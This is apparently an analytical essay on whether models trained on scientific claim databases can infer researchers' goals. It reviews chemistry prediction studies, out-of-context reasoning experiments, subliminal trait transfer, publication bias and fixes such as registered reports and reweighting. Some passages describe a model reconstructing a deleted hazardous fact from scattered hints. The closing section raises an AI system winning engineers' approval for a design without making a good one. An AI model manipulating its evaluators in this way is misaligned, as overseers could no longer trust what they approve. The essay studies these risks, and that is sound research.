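Genheden, Mårdh and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction of the Chemical Context for Buchwald‐Hartwig Coupling Reactions*, trained models on electronic laboratory notebooks from the drug company AstraZeneca. The models' top three predictions included the right set of added chemicals about 90% of the time. The team warns that such models need regular retraining because chemists change what they use. The underlying chemistry doesn't change, so a model that goes out of date for this reason must have learned current practice to some extent. Fashion need not explain the change in what chemists use, since new and better reagents also appear.

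Chemists can also collect data that depend less on habit. *Considerations in Pursuing Reaction Scope Generality* describes a project by Grzybowski and Burke, the two senior members of Beker's team, in which an algorithm chose which Suzuki–Miyaura reactions to run next. It chose from 48 combinations of solvent, base, temperature and catalyst, and 11 pairs of starting materials. It learned from both high-yield conditions and low-yield ones, which are scarce in the literature.

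### Recognizing a laboratory and representing its goals

Blevins and Quigley write that models can predict activity by inferring "chemist goals", but their experiments support a narrower claim. The first stage attributes an anonymous molecule to a likely laboratory. Deleting authors' names and paper identifiers from a claim database wouldn't prevent this, because the molecule's structure is part of the claim.

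This attribution would have limits in practice. The classifier needed authors' names for training, and every test molecule came from one of 1,815 prolific authors. A real database also contains molecules from thousands of less prolific chemists. This kind of classifier would assign each of those molecules to someone on its list, and would be wrong unless a listed author had co-authored the paper.

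The work on reaction conditions involves a different level of inference because it predicts researchers' choices. The activity and materials results depend on linking a record to its likely laboratory and then using that laboratory's track record. For example, molecules of a certain kind tend to come from a laboratory whose compounds usually work on a given protein. None of these predictions requires a model to represent what the laboratory wants. A group that has spent ten years making molecules for one receptor may want a new drug or a tool for studying the receptor, and either goal fits the same record.

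As with the belcitran team, telling the goals apart would require a situation where they lead to different choices, such as the discovery that drugs acting on the receptor cause dangerous heart problems. A group that wants a drug would then probably abandon the receptor or redesign its molecules, while a group that wants a research tool might carry on as before. None of these studies tested whether a model can predict which groups change course, a test that would require dated records and independent evidence of what each group wanted, such as its grant applications.

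The studies also don't establish whether ordinary models use this shortcut. Blevins and Quigley deliberately trained a model to identify authors, using names as labels. A model trained only on structures and measurements never receives those names, and a similar AUROC doesn't show that it makes its predictions in the same way. It would help to compare the two models' mistakes molecule by molecule, and to test the structure model on laboratories absent from its training data. Its score should fall in that test if it had been relying on recognizing laboratories. Blevins and Quigley recommend the second test but don't report running it.

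## What language models infer from scattered facts and published findings

The chemistry models could only output predictions such as yields and activities, so nobody could ask them what a laboratory was trying to achieve. A language model can at least give an answer. Suppose one were trained on thousands of claims about belcitran, none of which mentioned a motive. To infer that the manufacturer was avoiding strong rivals, it would have to combine many records, since none of them states this.

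*Connecting the Dots* (2024) was the first systematic demonstration that language models can draw conclusions of this kind. It was motivated by the concern that a model might piece together a hazardous fact from hints scattered across its training data, even if a developer had deleted every mention of the fact. The paper calls this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is "out-of-context" because the model sees the evidence only during training and can't look at it when it answers.

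### Naming a city from its distances

In one of their five tasks, the model had to work out the identity of a hidden city:

1. Take Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and replace each name with a code such as "City 50337".
2. Write 5,045 short exchanges about each one, giving its distance or compass direction from a known city. For example, City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. Use only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model can't simply borrow the location of a neighbour, and add noise so that the distances don't match figures it has memorized.
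3. Fine-tune GPT-3.5 on the 25,225 exchanges, which means continuing the training of a model that has already learned from ordinary text. Do this for ten copies of the model, with different codes and wording.
4. Ask questions of a kind that never appeared in the fine-tuning data, such as which country City 50337 is in or what people eat there. The model must answer without writing out any reasoning.

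One exchange gives the distance from a known city to the hidden one, which places the hidden city somewhere on a circle around the known city. A few more exchanges like this leave Paris as the only possible location.

The models predicted distances to faraway cities with an average error of 283 km. They did worse on cities within 2,000 km, a range missing from their training. On the questions about country, city and food, they consistently beat a baseline that measured how often they gave the same answer when asked about the wrong code, so they had linked Paris to City 50337 in particular. An ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the exchanges into its prompt, though they didn't let it reason step by step either.

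Two of the other tasks are closer to a claim database. In one, the models were trained only on the results of individual coin flips and could then report how biased each coin was. Estimating how often a company picks a weak rival is much the same problem. In the other, the training data were numbers produced by a mixture of two functions, with neither function named and no hint that there were two. This is roughly the situation in a pooled claim database, and the model could still list both functions.

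The results were unreliable, especially when a smaller model had to learn something complicated. In a task with 19 mathematical functions, for instance, GPT-3.5 never learned some of them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. Since both are now several generations old, their failures are weak evidence about current models.

*Connecting the Dots* shows that a model can combine scattered evidence, but in its tasks the evidence pointed to one answer. Enough distances, for example, rule out every city except Paris. A research team's goal is harder to infer, and better models won't change that, because any number of claims of the same kind may still fit more than one goal, as with the belcitran team's selective reporting.

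### Recognizing a source from its description

A model may also read general statements about a company and later have to recognize that company's work. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested this kind of inference with three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of the chatbots, without examples of their replies. They then showed the models a conversation in one chatbot's style and asked for the chatbot's name.

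Only GPT-4o succeeded, and only with Pangolin. Seeing Axolotl's replies made it less likely to answer "Axolotl" than seeing no examples. The models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot.

In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in stages on replies with more and more vowel-initial words. A copy first trained on the descriptions adopted the habit more strongly than one that wasn't. So training a model on descriptions of a behaviour can affect how it learns from examples of that behaviour, even when it can't reliably identify their source. The equivalent for belcitran would be a model trained first on accounts of the manufacturer's tactics and then on anonymous trial results. The evidence for this kind of attribution is thin, because there was only one clear success among three chatbots, and all three had much more obvious habits than a drug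 company does.

### Why subliminal learning is different

Subliminal learning also involves hidden information in plain-looking data, but through a different mechanism. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to like owls and had it continue sequences of integers. A second model trained on those numbers also named the owl as its favourite animal. This worked only when the two models were very similar, such as versions of the same base model. According to Alex Cloud, one of the researchers, even the model that generated the numbers can't match them to traits better than chance.

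Any reader can use a run of weak rivals as evidence, even a statistician who is nothing like the researchers. Subliminal learning, by contrast, would at most transfer traits from the language model that extracted the claims to a closely related model. It may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that in the open models they tested, it depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the model. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights.

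### Learning what journals and readers reward

In several studies from 2026, researchers trained language models to judge research ideas, an ability they call "scientific taste". The models learned from records of what journals accepted, what other researchers cited or what scientists said they liked. They therefore learned about a field's incentives and preferences, and the studies indicate how much of that information can be inferred from the content of an idea.

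In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned models to predict the prestige of the journal an article appeared in. Experts had sorted the journals in eight fields into four tiers. The researchers rewrote each article as a short pitch that gave its research question and theoretical framing but left out the methods, results, authors and journal name. They trained the models to predict the tier on about 2,100 to 5,600 pitches per field and tested them on articles that appeared after June 2025.

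Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model for each field scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology. In management, Gong and colleagues also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, along with 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers:

| Who judged the management pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model (Qwen3-4B) | 59.2% |
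| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Editors and board members, individual average | 36.2% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Junior researchers, individual average | 31.7% |
| Eleven leading models without fine-tuning, average | 31.1% |

The human comparison reflects less badly on the editors than it appears to. The majority vote covers only the 89 of 120 pitches on which one tier got the most votes, and about three experts on average rated each pitch. The model was also trained on 4,479 pitches labeled with the right answers, so it had learned where articles like these are published, while the editors judged each idea without most of what they normally see in a manuscript.

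The models may also have learned to recognize journals. The management articles came from just 19 journals, which differ in subject. If one top journal often publishes studies of a particular topic, a model could assign that topic to the top tier without judging the quality of the idea. Gong and colleagues reply that if superficial clues were enough, models without fine-tuning would not have scored close to chance. But those models had never been shown which topics went with which tier, so they could not have used such clues. The largest management model fell from 55.0% in management to an average of 37.9% in the other seven fields, which suggests that much of what it had learned was specific to management. Testing the models on journals absent from their training data would help settle the question.

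In another test, they shortened the management pitches to brief statements of the idea, removing much of the theoretical framing and the language about the study's contribution. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but accuracy for GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model, fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. At least for the larger model, most of the signal was in the choice of question rather than the wording.

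Citations are a different record of what researchers value. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 720,341 pairs of papers for *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. Their models read both titles and abstracts, wrote out some reasoning and chose one paper. An answer counted only if the model chose the more-cited paper in both orders, so independent random guesses would score about 25%.

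The best model scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before this training. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without it, so a general model may already be good at predicting what gets cited. Its training data may also have included some of the test papers, which dated from 2024 or earlier, or discussions of them. On papers from 2025, the best model scored 83.1%, up from 71.7% before training. The improvement remained when Tong and colleagues used only papers that appeared after the original models' release, so memory of those papers can't explain it.

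They also checked whether the models were just recognizing successful researchers. In 541 pairs, both papers were linked to the same faculty member, and in another 245 the papers covered closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points. This is better evidence than the chemistry studies could offer that the models weren't relying on the author's identity, though a faculty member's co-authors may differ from one paper to the next.

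Tong and colleagues then used a judge model trained on citations to reward another model's proposals for follow-up studies. Three other language models preferred the trained model's proposals to those of the untrained version about 80% of the time. This shows that a preference learned from citations can steer a model's choice of topics, but nobody carried out the proposed studies, so it is unknown whether the topics are better.

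For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) sent scientists with recent preprints five AI-written hypotheses based on their own papers, and 6,749 scientists returned ratings. A model trained on these ratings correctly identified which of two hypotheses an author had rated higher 69% of the time for novelty in biology and 62% for feasibility. Human peer reviewers comparing conference submissions, which is a different task, agree with one another about 61% of the time.

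The scientists also rated ideas that resembled their own as more likely to be true and more feasible, so a model that learns from such ratings may learn some of that bias.

| Study | What the model read | What it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | rewritten pitches with the question and theory | journal tier |
| Tong and colleagues | titles, abstracts and publication dates | which paper had more citations |
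| Bao and colleagues | AI-written hypotheses | which one an author rated higher |

None of these models was given neutral claims. The pitches come closest because they are rewritten and anonymous, but they still have the framing that neutral extraction would remove, and they lack the results, which it would keep. In all three studies, the labels also came from outside the text. A pooled claim database has no such labels, and it contains only the claims that passed selection.

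A model's prediction of what a field rewards doesn't show what a particular researcher wanted. Even a very accurate model would give a fashionable question the same score whatever the team's reason for asking it.

### What models inherit from missing failures

Although 22% of the TESS survey experiments had null results, a model that learned perfectly from the published ones would predict a null rate of only 9%. More published results from the same source would only make it more confident in that figure, which is accurate for published papers but too low for new experiments.

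This follows from arithmetic, but whether missing failures also change how language models reason about science is an empirical question. The 2026 papers on AI scientists mix measurements with conjecture.

In the most relevant measurement, Bao and colleagues gave 26 language models the background and central puzzle from recent preprints, asked for hypotheses, and counted null hypotheses, such as "A has no effect on B". Human authors seldom proposed these, and every model did so even less often, including two that could search the web.

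Bao and colleagues think this happens because null findings rarely reach the training data. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by training one model with the missing results and another without them. Another possible cause is that companies tune their models to give answers people like, and users who ask for a hypothesis may prefer one that predicts an effect. The human benchmark is also flawed because its hypotheses came from finished papers, and some researchers change a hypothesis to fit their results. An author who found no effect could have written the null hypothesis afterwards, whereas the models had to propose theirs without any results.

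The same team examined the abstracts of nearly 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts with no null claims had been falling in medicine and social science, but rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If language models caused this, as Bao and colleagues believe, future claim databases will contain even fewer null results. But the timing alone can't rule out other changes in what researchers published or how they wrote their abstracts.

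In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that the literature leaves out failed experiments and practical knowledge that chemists seldom write down, such as which published recipes need unmentioned adjustments. Scaling up a model or letting it search the literature wouldn't supply this information, because nobody recorded it.

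Bisht and colleagues support this argument with two earlier studies. In 2016, Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model using unpublished failed syntheses, and it was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new crystals. In 2025, Ding and Li found that language models in simulated research could extend known results but failed to notice when the evidence called for abandoning a hypothesis. The first study shows that records of failure can be useful, but measuring how much their absence hurts a model's performance would require comparing this model with an otherwise identical one trained only on successes. The weakness Ding and Li found fits the argument, but training data without failures is only one possible cause. Bisht and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 12 leading models proposed similar hypotheses. They link this similarity mainly to the way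 companies tune models after the initial training.

In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) estimates the "null result gap", which is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that hold up. For psychology, Chauhan takes these to be 92% and 36%, a gap of 0.56. The 36% comes from a project that attempted to replicate 100 studies, and a failed replication doesn't always mean the original was wrong. Chauhan describes the figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

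Chauhan then argues that an AI scientist would amplify this gap when it retrieves papers, writes about them and evaluates its own ideas. Chauhan assumes multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 for these stages, which give a combined factor of 2.18. The multipliers are based on related research but weren't measured in a working system, so the result illustrates how small biases could compound and isn't an empirical finding. The definition also requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the calculation can't represent a system that reduces the bias, for example by searching trial registries for unpublished studies.

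### The missing experiment and the problem of earlier training

None of these studies trained a model on neutral claims alone and then tested whether it had inferred researchers' intentions. It isn't clear that anyone has run such an experiment. Fine-tuning an existing language model on a claim database would be the easiest way to try, but the result would be hard to interpret because the model would already have learned from ordinary text.

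One difficulty is that a language model may remember the papers behind the claims, including their authors' wording and motives. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing test data the model is less likely to have seen. Gong and colleagues used recent articles, but acknowledge that they can't verify what commercial models were trained on. Bao and colleagues avoided arXiv, a preprint site that is heavily represented in training data. They also compared 8,000 random paragraphs from their preprints with a sample of a public training corpus and found no real matches.

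The other difficulty, which new papers don't solve, is that the model has already learned a lot about people. In the hidden-city task, GPT-3.5 had already learned that Paris exists and is in France, so it only had to use the distances to connect a code to that city. A model fine-tuned on belcitran claims could similarly connect the manufacturer to the familiar idea of a company that protects its sales. It might even answer that the manufacturer was protecting its sales without using the claims, because that is a reasonable guess about any drug company.

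The baseline from *Connecting the Dots* suggests a way to detect such guesses. Researchers could replace the companies' names with meaningless codes, then fine-tune one copy of the model on the correctly matched claims and a second on claims shuffled among the codes. If both copies attributed the same goals to the same codes, the claims contributed nothing. If only the first copy got the goals right, the claims contained enough information for the model to identify a goal from among those it already understood. Neither result would show whether a model could develop the idea of a goal from claims alone.

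To find that out, researchers would have to train a model from scratch on claims. They could then test its predictions in a new situation, such as the manufacturer buying the rights to ordanil. They couldn't just ask the model what the manufacturer wanted, because it would have had little chance to learn what the question means. A simulated database would make this test easier, because the researchers would know the right answer, having assigned each imaginary company a goal. They could then compare the model with a simpler one that only tracks each company's habits.

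A failed fine-tuning experiment would still be informative. An existing language model starts with a rich understanding of motives, so if it couldn't identify goals from a large, well-organized claim database, a model of similar size trained only on those claims would probably struggle too. A success would be much weaker evidence about the claims-only model, which would have to develop its understanding of motives from the claims alone.

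## Changing the data so that it says less about researchers

A developer who wants a model to learn about science without learning about scientists could try to change the data before training on it. Some methods change how researchers produce claims, so that what they test, report and publish depends less on what they want. Others alter the claims after collection, for example by deleting their sources or giving some rows more weight. Both approaches have drawbacks, and both leave some information about the researchers in the data.

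### Publishing studies whatever they find

A registry is a public list where researchers describe a study, ideally before it begins. It doesn't force anyone to publish, but it shows which studies exist. If a registry lists ten trials of belcitran and the claim database has results from six, readers know that the results of four are missing.

Registered reports go further by changing when a journal decides what to publish:

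1. The authors submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before they collect any data.
2. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the methods can answer it.
3. If they are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the study, a promise called in-principle acceptance.
4. The authors run the study, and the journal publishes the results whatever they are, provided that the authors kept to their plan.

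At that journal, the publication probability p(z) should then no longer depend on z.

In 2021, Scheel and colleagues compared registered reports with ordinary articles in psychology, using the first hypothesis in each paper. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, reports that the data supported 96% of the hypotheses in ordinary articles and 44% of those in registered reports. If the hypotheses in both formats were equally promising, a supported hypothesis would have to be about 30 times as likely as an unsupported one to appear in an ordinary article.

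The two formats may not test equally promising hypotheses, though. Researchers might choose a registered report because they doubt a hypothesis and want credit for the study even if the results don't support it. Scheel and colleagues also chose their ordinary articles by searching for a phrase about testing a hypothesis, and didn't match them to the registered reports by journal or topic. O'Mahony therefore matched each of 170 registered reports to two ordinary articles from the same journal and period, on the most similar topic possible. The registered reports still supported their hypotheses less often. Matching can't rule out differences between the researchers, and O'Mahony says more research is needed to establish cause and effect.

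The gap seems to be smaller in sport science. Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* that 54% of all the hypotheses in registered reports were supported, compared with 79% of those in ordinary articles. The same calculation gives a factor of about 3. But they could find only ten registered reports to include, and when they counted just the first hypothesis in each paper, the gap (70% against 86%) could have been due to chance.

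Trial registration has also been associated with fewer positive results, even without a promise of publication. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart disease trials of drugs and supplements, all funded by a US government institute. According to The Publication Plan's *Likelihood of “negative” publications from large NHLBI clinical trials has increased* (2015), 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Registration was strongly associated with the change, but standard treatment for heart disease may also have improved, which would make it harder for a new drug to show a benefit.

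Parapsychology is an unusual test of preregistration because many scientists doubt that psychic effects exist. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, report significant results in 16% of registered studies and 46.6% of unregistered ones. If psychic effects don't exist and each study made a single test, only about 5% should have been significant, so registration may have removed much of the bias but not all of it.

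Registered reports lose little scientific content, though they suit planned tests better than chance discoveries. They also give reviewers more influence over which questions researchers study. A database built only from registered reports would contain less evidence of which results people preferred, but it would still show which questions authors and reviewers thought were worth asking.

### Registration with and without an analysis plan

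Registration may do little unless researchers also say how they will analyse the data. For *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomized trials published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. The main economics registry requires only a rough description of a trial. Researchers can add a pre-analysis plan, and about half do. The plan sets out the outcomes, the statistical models and the rules for cleaning the data.

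To measure publication bias, the team used Andrews and Kasy's comparison of precise and imprecise estimates:

| Trials | Articles | Chance of publication for a significant result, relative to an insignificant one |
|---|---|---|
| Not registered before the trial ended | 231 | 1.67 |
| Registered before the trial ended | 83 | 1.65 |
| Registered, without a plan | 39 | 2.09 |
| Registered, with a plan | 44 | 1.38 |

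Registration alone made no visible difference, but trials with a plan had less bias than registered trials without one. Among results close to the 5% significance threshold, the share on the significant side was about 10 percentage points lower in trials with a plan than in registered trials without one. There was no such difference at the 10% threshold.

Brodeur and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison in advance, and they call it exploratory. They found no clear difference in results near the threshold between trials with a plan and unregistered trials, so part of the contrast comes from the poor record of registered trials without a plan. Economists also chose whether to write a plan, and those who did may have been less inclined to p-hack anyway. The team warns that the association might not hold if journals made plans compulsory.

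A registration can also be too vague to restrict anyone. For example, it might list "health outcomes", which could mean almost anything, instead of the number of people who have a cardiac arrest. About a third of the 4,893 results in the registered articles were for unregistered outcomes. Eight of the 83 articles reported none of their registered outcomes.

Brodeur and colleagues cite mixed evidence from medicine on registration requirements. A 2022 study by Oostrom found that the requirements reduced the advantage that sponsors' drugs have in trials, but an unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys found no visible effect on the distribution of P values near the significance thresholds.

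If a developer deleted every result that was missing from the registration, this sample would lose about 1,600 of its 4,893 results. Some of those may come from p-hacking, but others may be discoveries that nobody could have planned, or better analyses that researchers devised after many participants dropped out. Marking the results as unplanned instead would keep them in the data. Researchers with few assistants also find it harder to make time to write a detailed plan.

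Plans also add new evidence of researchers' intentions, since they state what the researchers wanted to know and sometimes what they expected to find. To hide those goals, a developer would have to use the plans to find missing results and then leave them out of the training data.

### Reporting every planned result

A plan prevents selective reporting only if researchers publish the results of everything in it. Because the original questionnaires for the TESS survey experiments are available, researchers can check what the published papers left out. Brodeur and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Franco and colleagues, which found that about 40% of the papers left out at least one experimental condition and about 70% left out at least one outcome.

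The obvious remedy is a full outcome table, with a row for every planned result. Suppose the protocol for a new belcitran trial lists three outcomes, two groups of patients, two ways of handling people who drop out, and two doses of the comparison drug, ordanil. The table then has 24 rows (3 × 2 × 2 × 2), each with an estimate, a standard error and the number of patients. If the team couldn't measure something, its row stays in the table, with the reason. Even if belcitran were no better than ordanil, we would expect about one of the 24 results to be significant by chance, but readers would see it alongside the other 23.

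Economists have proposed a similar arrangement. In the version Brodeur and colleagues describe, researchers would publish a short report with the result of each planned analysis, alongside a main paper that could depart from the plan.

Full tables add scientific content, but they also make it easier to mistake a minor outcome in a small subgroup for the main test. Labelling the primary outcome prevents that mistake but also reveals what the team cared about most. Deleting the label might not hide that priority, because researchers usually choose the number of patients to suit the primary outcome. The table also contains only what the team decided to measure, so if the protocol leaves out pain and includes only weak competing treatments, all 24 rows will reflect those decisions.

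### Letting a procedure choose the experiments

Researchers can loosen the connection between topics and goals by using a procedure to choose the experiments. A systematic screen tests everything on a list, such as every gene in a genome. Random sampling tests only a subset picked at random by a computer, which costs less when the list is very long. Simulation replaces laboratory experiments with calculations, so it can cover combinations that nobody has the time or materials to try.

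The amine experiments described earlier suggest that random sampling can also help science, because the model trained on random reactions recognized far more of the successful ones. But Jia and colleagues still chose the 55 amines, the family of crystals and the range of acidity from which the computer drew its conditions.

The mathematics of information makes this limit precise. Let G again be a team's goal, D the list of possible experiments that the team draws up, and S the claims that result. Suppose that a computer draws the experiments fairly and the team publishes every result. The goal can then affect the claims only through the list, so the data processing inequality gives

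I(G;S) ≤ I(G;D)

The claims can't reveal more about the goal than the list does, but a large sample can reveal nearly as much because it shows what the list contained. If belcitran's manufacturer picks rival drugs at random from a list of ten, all at half the usual dose, the random choice reveals nothing about the company, but every row records a half dose.

Jablonka makes a similar criticism of automated laboratories. Most automated screens search for a particular property using a limited set of building blocks, which creates patterns that models can use as shortcuts. Jablonka suggests setting up organizations to produce diverse data at scale, perhaps aiming for the lowest cost per reproducible measurement instead of pursuing a research agenda. This would probably weaken the traces of individual laboratories, but it would also fill the database with whatever is cheap to measure, which is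 a trace of the organization's own goal.

Random sampling uses some resources on experiments that an expert would have rejected, sometimes for good reasons. It also doesn't follow up surprising results, whereas a chemist who notices one can run ten more experiments around it. Simulation can only produce results that follow from its equations and approximations. A simulated database of migraine drugs might record how tightly each molecule binds to a protein, but it couldn't establish whether patients get better. Someone also has to decide which proteins and properties are worth simulating.

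### Deleting sources and dates

For claims that already exist, deletion is the cheapest remedy. Each deletion has a scientific cost and leaves other clues in place:

| Change | What readers can no longer do | What can still reveal the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Pool claims without paper identifiers | Spot a switched outcome, or distinguish three results from one trial from three separate trials | The field's overall pattern of choices, and shared details that link rows |
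| Delete authors and funders | Check whether results depend on who did the work or paid for it | Product names, molecular structures and habitual doses |
| Delete dates | See which findings are out of date, or test a model's predictions on later work | Materials and methods typical of a period |
| Delete sample sizes and standard errors | Give precise studies more weight, or test for publication bias | The choice of subject, comparator and outcome |

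A developer could delete more clues, such as the figure of 412 adults that links the three belcitran rows. The developer might have to delete the standard errors too, because they are also distinctive and partly reflect the size of the trial. But deleting the drug's name would make the claims useless to a doctor who wants to know about belcitran.

Deletion also doesn't undo selection. Null results are still missing and average effects are still too large, so the data are less informative about researchers' choices but just as distorted by them.

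### Reweighting the published results

Reweighting tries to correct the distortion directly by giving each result a weight of 1/p(z). Pollsters do something similar when they reach too few young people and count each one more than once. Suppose that companies have run 40 trials of migraine drugs. They publish every significant result but only a quarter of the others:

| Result | Average benefit | Trials run | Trials published | Weight | Weighted number |
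|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 1.2 days a month | 20 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Not significant | 0.2 days a month | 20 | 5 | 4 | 20 |

The average benefit across all 40 trials is 0.7 days. In the published trials it is 1.0 days, because 20 of the 25 are significant. Counting each of the five nonsignificant ones four times brings the average back to 0.7 days.

Reweighting works this well only because the five published trials happen to be typical of the 20. If their average benefit were 0.5 days by luck, the reweighted average would be 0.85. Counting each of the five trials four times also multiplies any errors in them. The 25 published trials now carry only as much information as 16 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula that divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights (40² ÷ 100).

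A larger problem arises when some kinds of result are never published. Suppose that four of the 20 insignificant trials enrolled people over 65, that these patients had 0.8 more migraine days a month on the drug, and that the companies published none of the four. The other 16 trials have an average benefit of 0.2 days, as do the five of them that were published. The true average across the 40 trials is now 0.6 days, but the reweighted average, which counts the five published trials of younger adults as 20, is still 0.7. More seriously, the database contains nothing about older patients, and reweighting can't fix this because there are no published trials of them to weight.

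The same applies to a pain score that a team measured but did not report, or to a trial against a strong rival treatment that nobody ran. Recovering the pain score requires the team's own records, and making the missing comparison requires a new trial.

The weights are also only as accurate as the estimate of p(z). About half the published results in the economics trials that Brodeur and colleagues studied were insignificant. Giving those a weight of 1.65, the overall estimate for the sample, would modestly raise their share, to 62%. But a weight of 34, the highly uncertain estimate for laboratory experiments in economics, would let a single unusual experiment dominate the average.

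Reweighting also adds explicit estimates to the database of how strongly authors and editors preferred significant results. A developer could instead include each of the five trials four times, but a model might detect the duplicates. Both versions still show which drugs, doses and outcomes people chose.

### Training a model to discard author information

A developer could also leave the database alone and control what the model learns from it. Blevins and Quigley mention adversarial debiasing as a possible remedy for the chemistry shortcut, though they didn't test it. A typical version works as follows:

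1. One part of the model, the encoder, turns each molecule into a list of numbers, and another part uses those numbers to predict the molecule's activity.
2. A separate model, the adversary, tries to name the author from the same numbers.
3. Training adjusts the encoder to make the activity predictions better and the adversary's guesses worse.
4. The adversary keeps learning as well, and the process continues until it can do no better than chance.

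If laboratories differ in how often their molecules work, hiding which laboratory made each molecule can make a model much less accurate. Suppose two laboratories have each made 100 molecules for the same protein, and 80 of the first laboratory's are active, compared with 20 of the second's. A perfect chemical model would label only the 100 active molecules "active". But anyone who saw its predictions could guess that each "active" molecule came from the first laboratory and each "inactive" one from the second, and be right 80% of the time.

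The model's labels reveal nothing about the laboratory only if it labels the same share of each laboratory's molecules active. If it labels 50 from each active, it misses at least 30 active molecules from the first laboratory and wrongly labels at least 30 from the second as active. Its accuracy is therefore at most 70%, and no other equal share does better. A model that used only the laboratory's identity to predict activity would be 80% accurate.

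Hiding authorship in ChEMBL could remove a substantial amount of useful chemical information, because the guesses about authorship there were closely tied to chemical structure. The actual amount is unknown. A model that can't distinguish Carrie Haskell-Luevano's molecules from anyone else's probably can't represent the unusual ring structures that may help the molecules act on their receptors.

A milder approach is to make recognizing the laboratory useless for prediction, rather than try to prevent it. Jablonka suggests designing datasets to resist misleading correlations. In the two-laboratory example, a developer could keep 20 active and 20 inactive molecules from each laboratory. Knowing the laboratory would then not help predict activity, so the model would be less likely to learn it. But this would mean discarding 120 of the 200 molecules, and someone could still identify the makers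 of the remaining 80 from their structures.

Adversarial training has limits even where the loss of accuracy is acceptable. If one adversary fails to identify the author, a stronger one might still succeed later. The developer needs author labels to train the adversary, so somebody has to keep the information that the model is supposed to discard. Hiding individual authors also doesn't hide a goal they share. If every drug company tests its products against weak competing drugs, a model can learn that habit without being able to tell the companies apart.

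### What author-disjoint splits can detect

Before adopting any of these remedies, a developer can test whether a model relies on recognizing its sources. The scaffold split in the ChEMBL experiments could put one laboratory's molecules in both the training and the test data. An author-disjoint split puts all of an author's molecules on the same side, so the model can't use anything it learned from that author's past results. The equivalent for a database of drug trials would be to train a model on trials from every manufacturer except belcitran's and then test it on belcitran's trials.

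Shared authorship complicates the split. If Alice has published with Bob and Bob has published with Carol, all three have to go on the same side. In a field where many people collaborate, chains of co-authors could connect most of the data, and the developer would have to leave out some papers to break them.

Suppose a model's AUROC falls from 0.66 on a scaffold split to 0.56 on an author-disjoint one. The model may have been recognizing laboratories, but new laboratories may also make molecules unlike any in the training data, which would be hard even for a model that relied only on chemistry. A useful control would test the model on equally unfamiliar molecules from laboratories in its training data. If the AUROC stays near 0.66, laboratory recognition becomes the more likely explanation for the drop. Blevins and Quigley also recommend reporting how well a model does with source information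 alone, and keeping the source metadata so that others can run such tests. Jablonka recommends splitting by date too, because a model can use the year as a shortcut.

An author-disjoint split measures the problem but doesn't fix it. The authors' habits are still in the data, and a developer who trains the final model on the whole database gives it the same shortcut. The split can also withhold scientific information from the model being tested. If a single laboratory has done all the work on some protein, holding out that laboratory leaves the model with no data on the protein.

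Even a good score shows only that the model can perform well without recognizing particular authors. Chemists in many laboratories use carbonate bases for the Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, so a model could learn that preference from half the laboratories and correctly predict the choices of the other half.

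## Hiding authors from an AI or labelling who said what

Removing traces of scientists from data also removes scientific information, so a developer needs a good reason to do it. The main reason is safety, since an AI system that knows little about people might be easier to check and less able to manipulate them.

Kumar and Garrabrant made this case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Ramana Kumar was then a researcher at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They distinguish what people really want from the procedures they use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a plan because it looks good. They worry about human models that represent those procedures.

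### Why an auditor should be a stranger to the system

Suppose engineers ask an AI system to design a city's transit network. They test it on invented cities, and its designs look sensible and come with good arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust these designs more if the system had no model of humans. If the system models transit but not engineers, a design that looks good most likely is good. If it also models what convinces engineers, it could win their approval without a good design.

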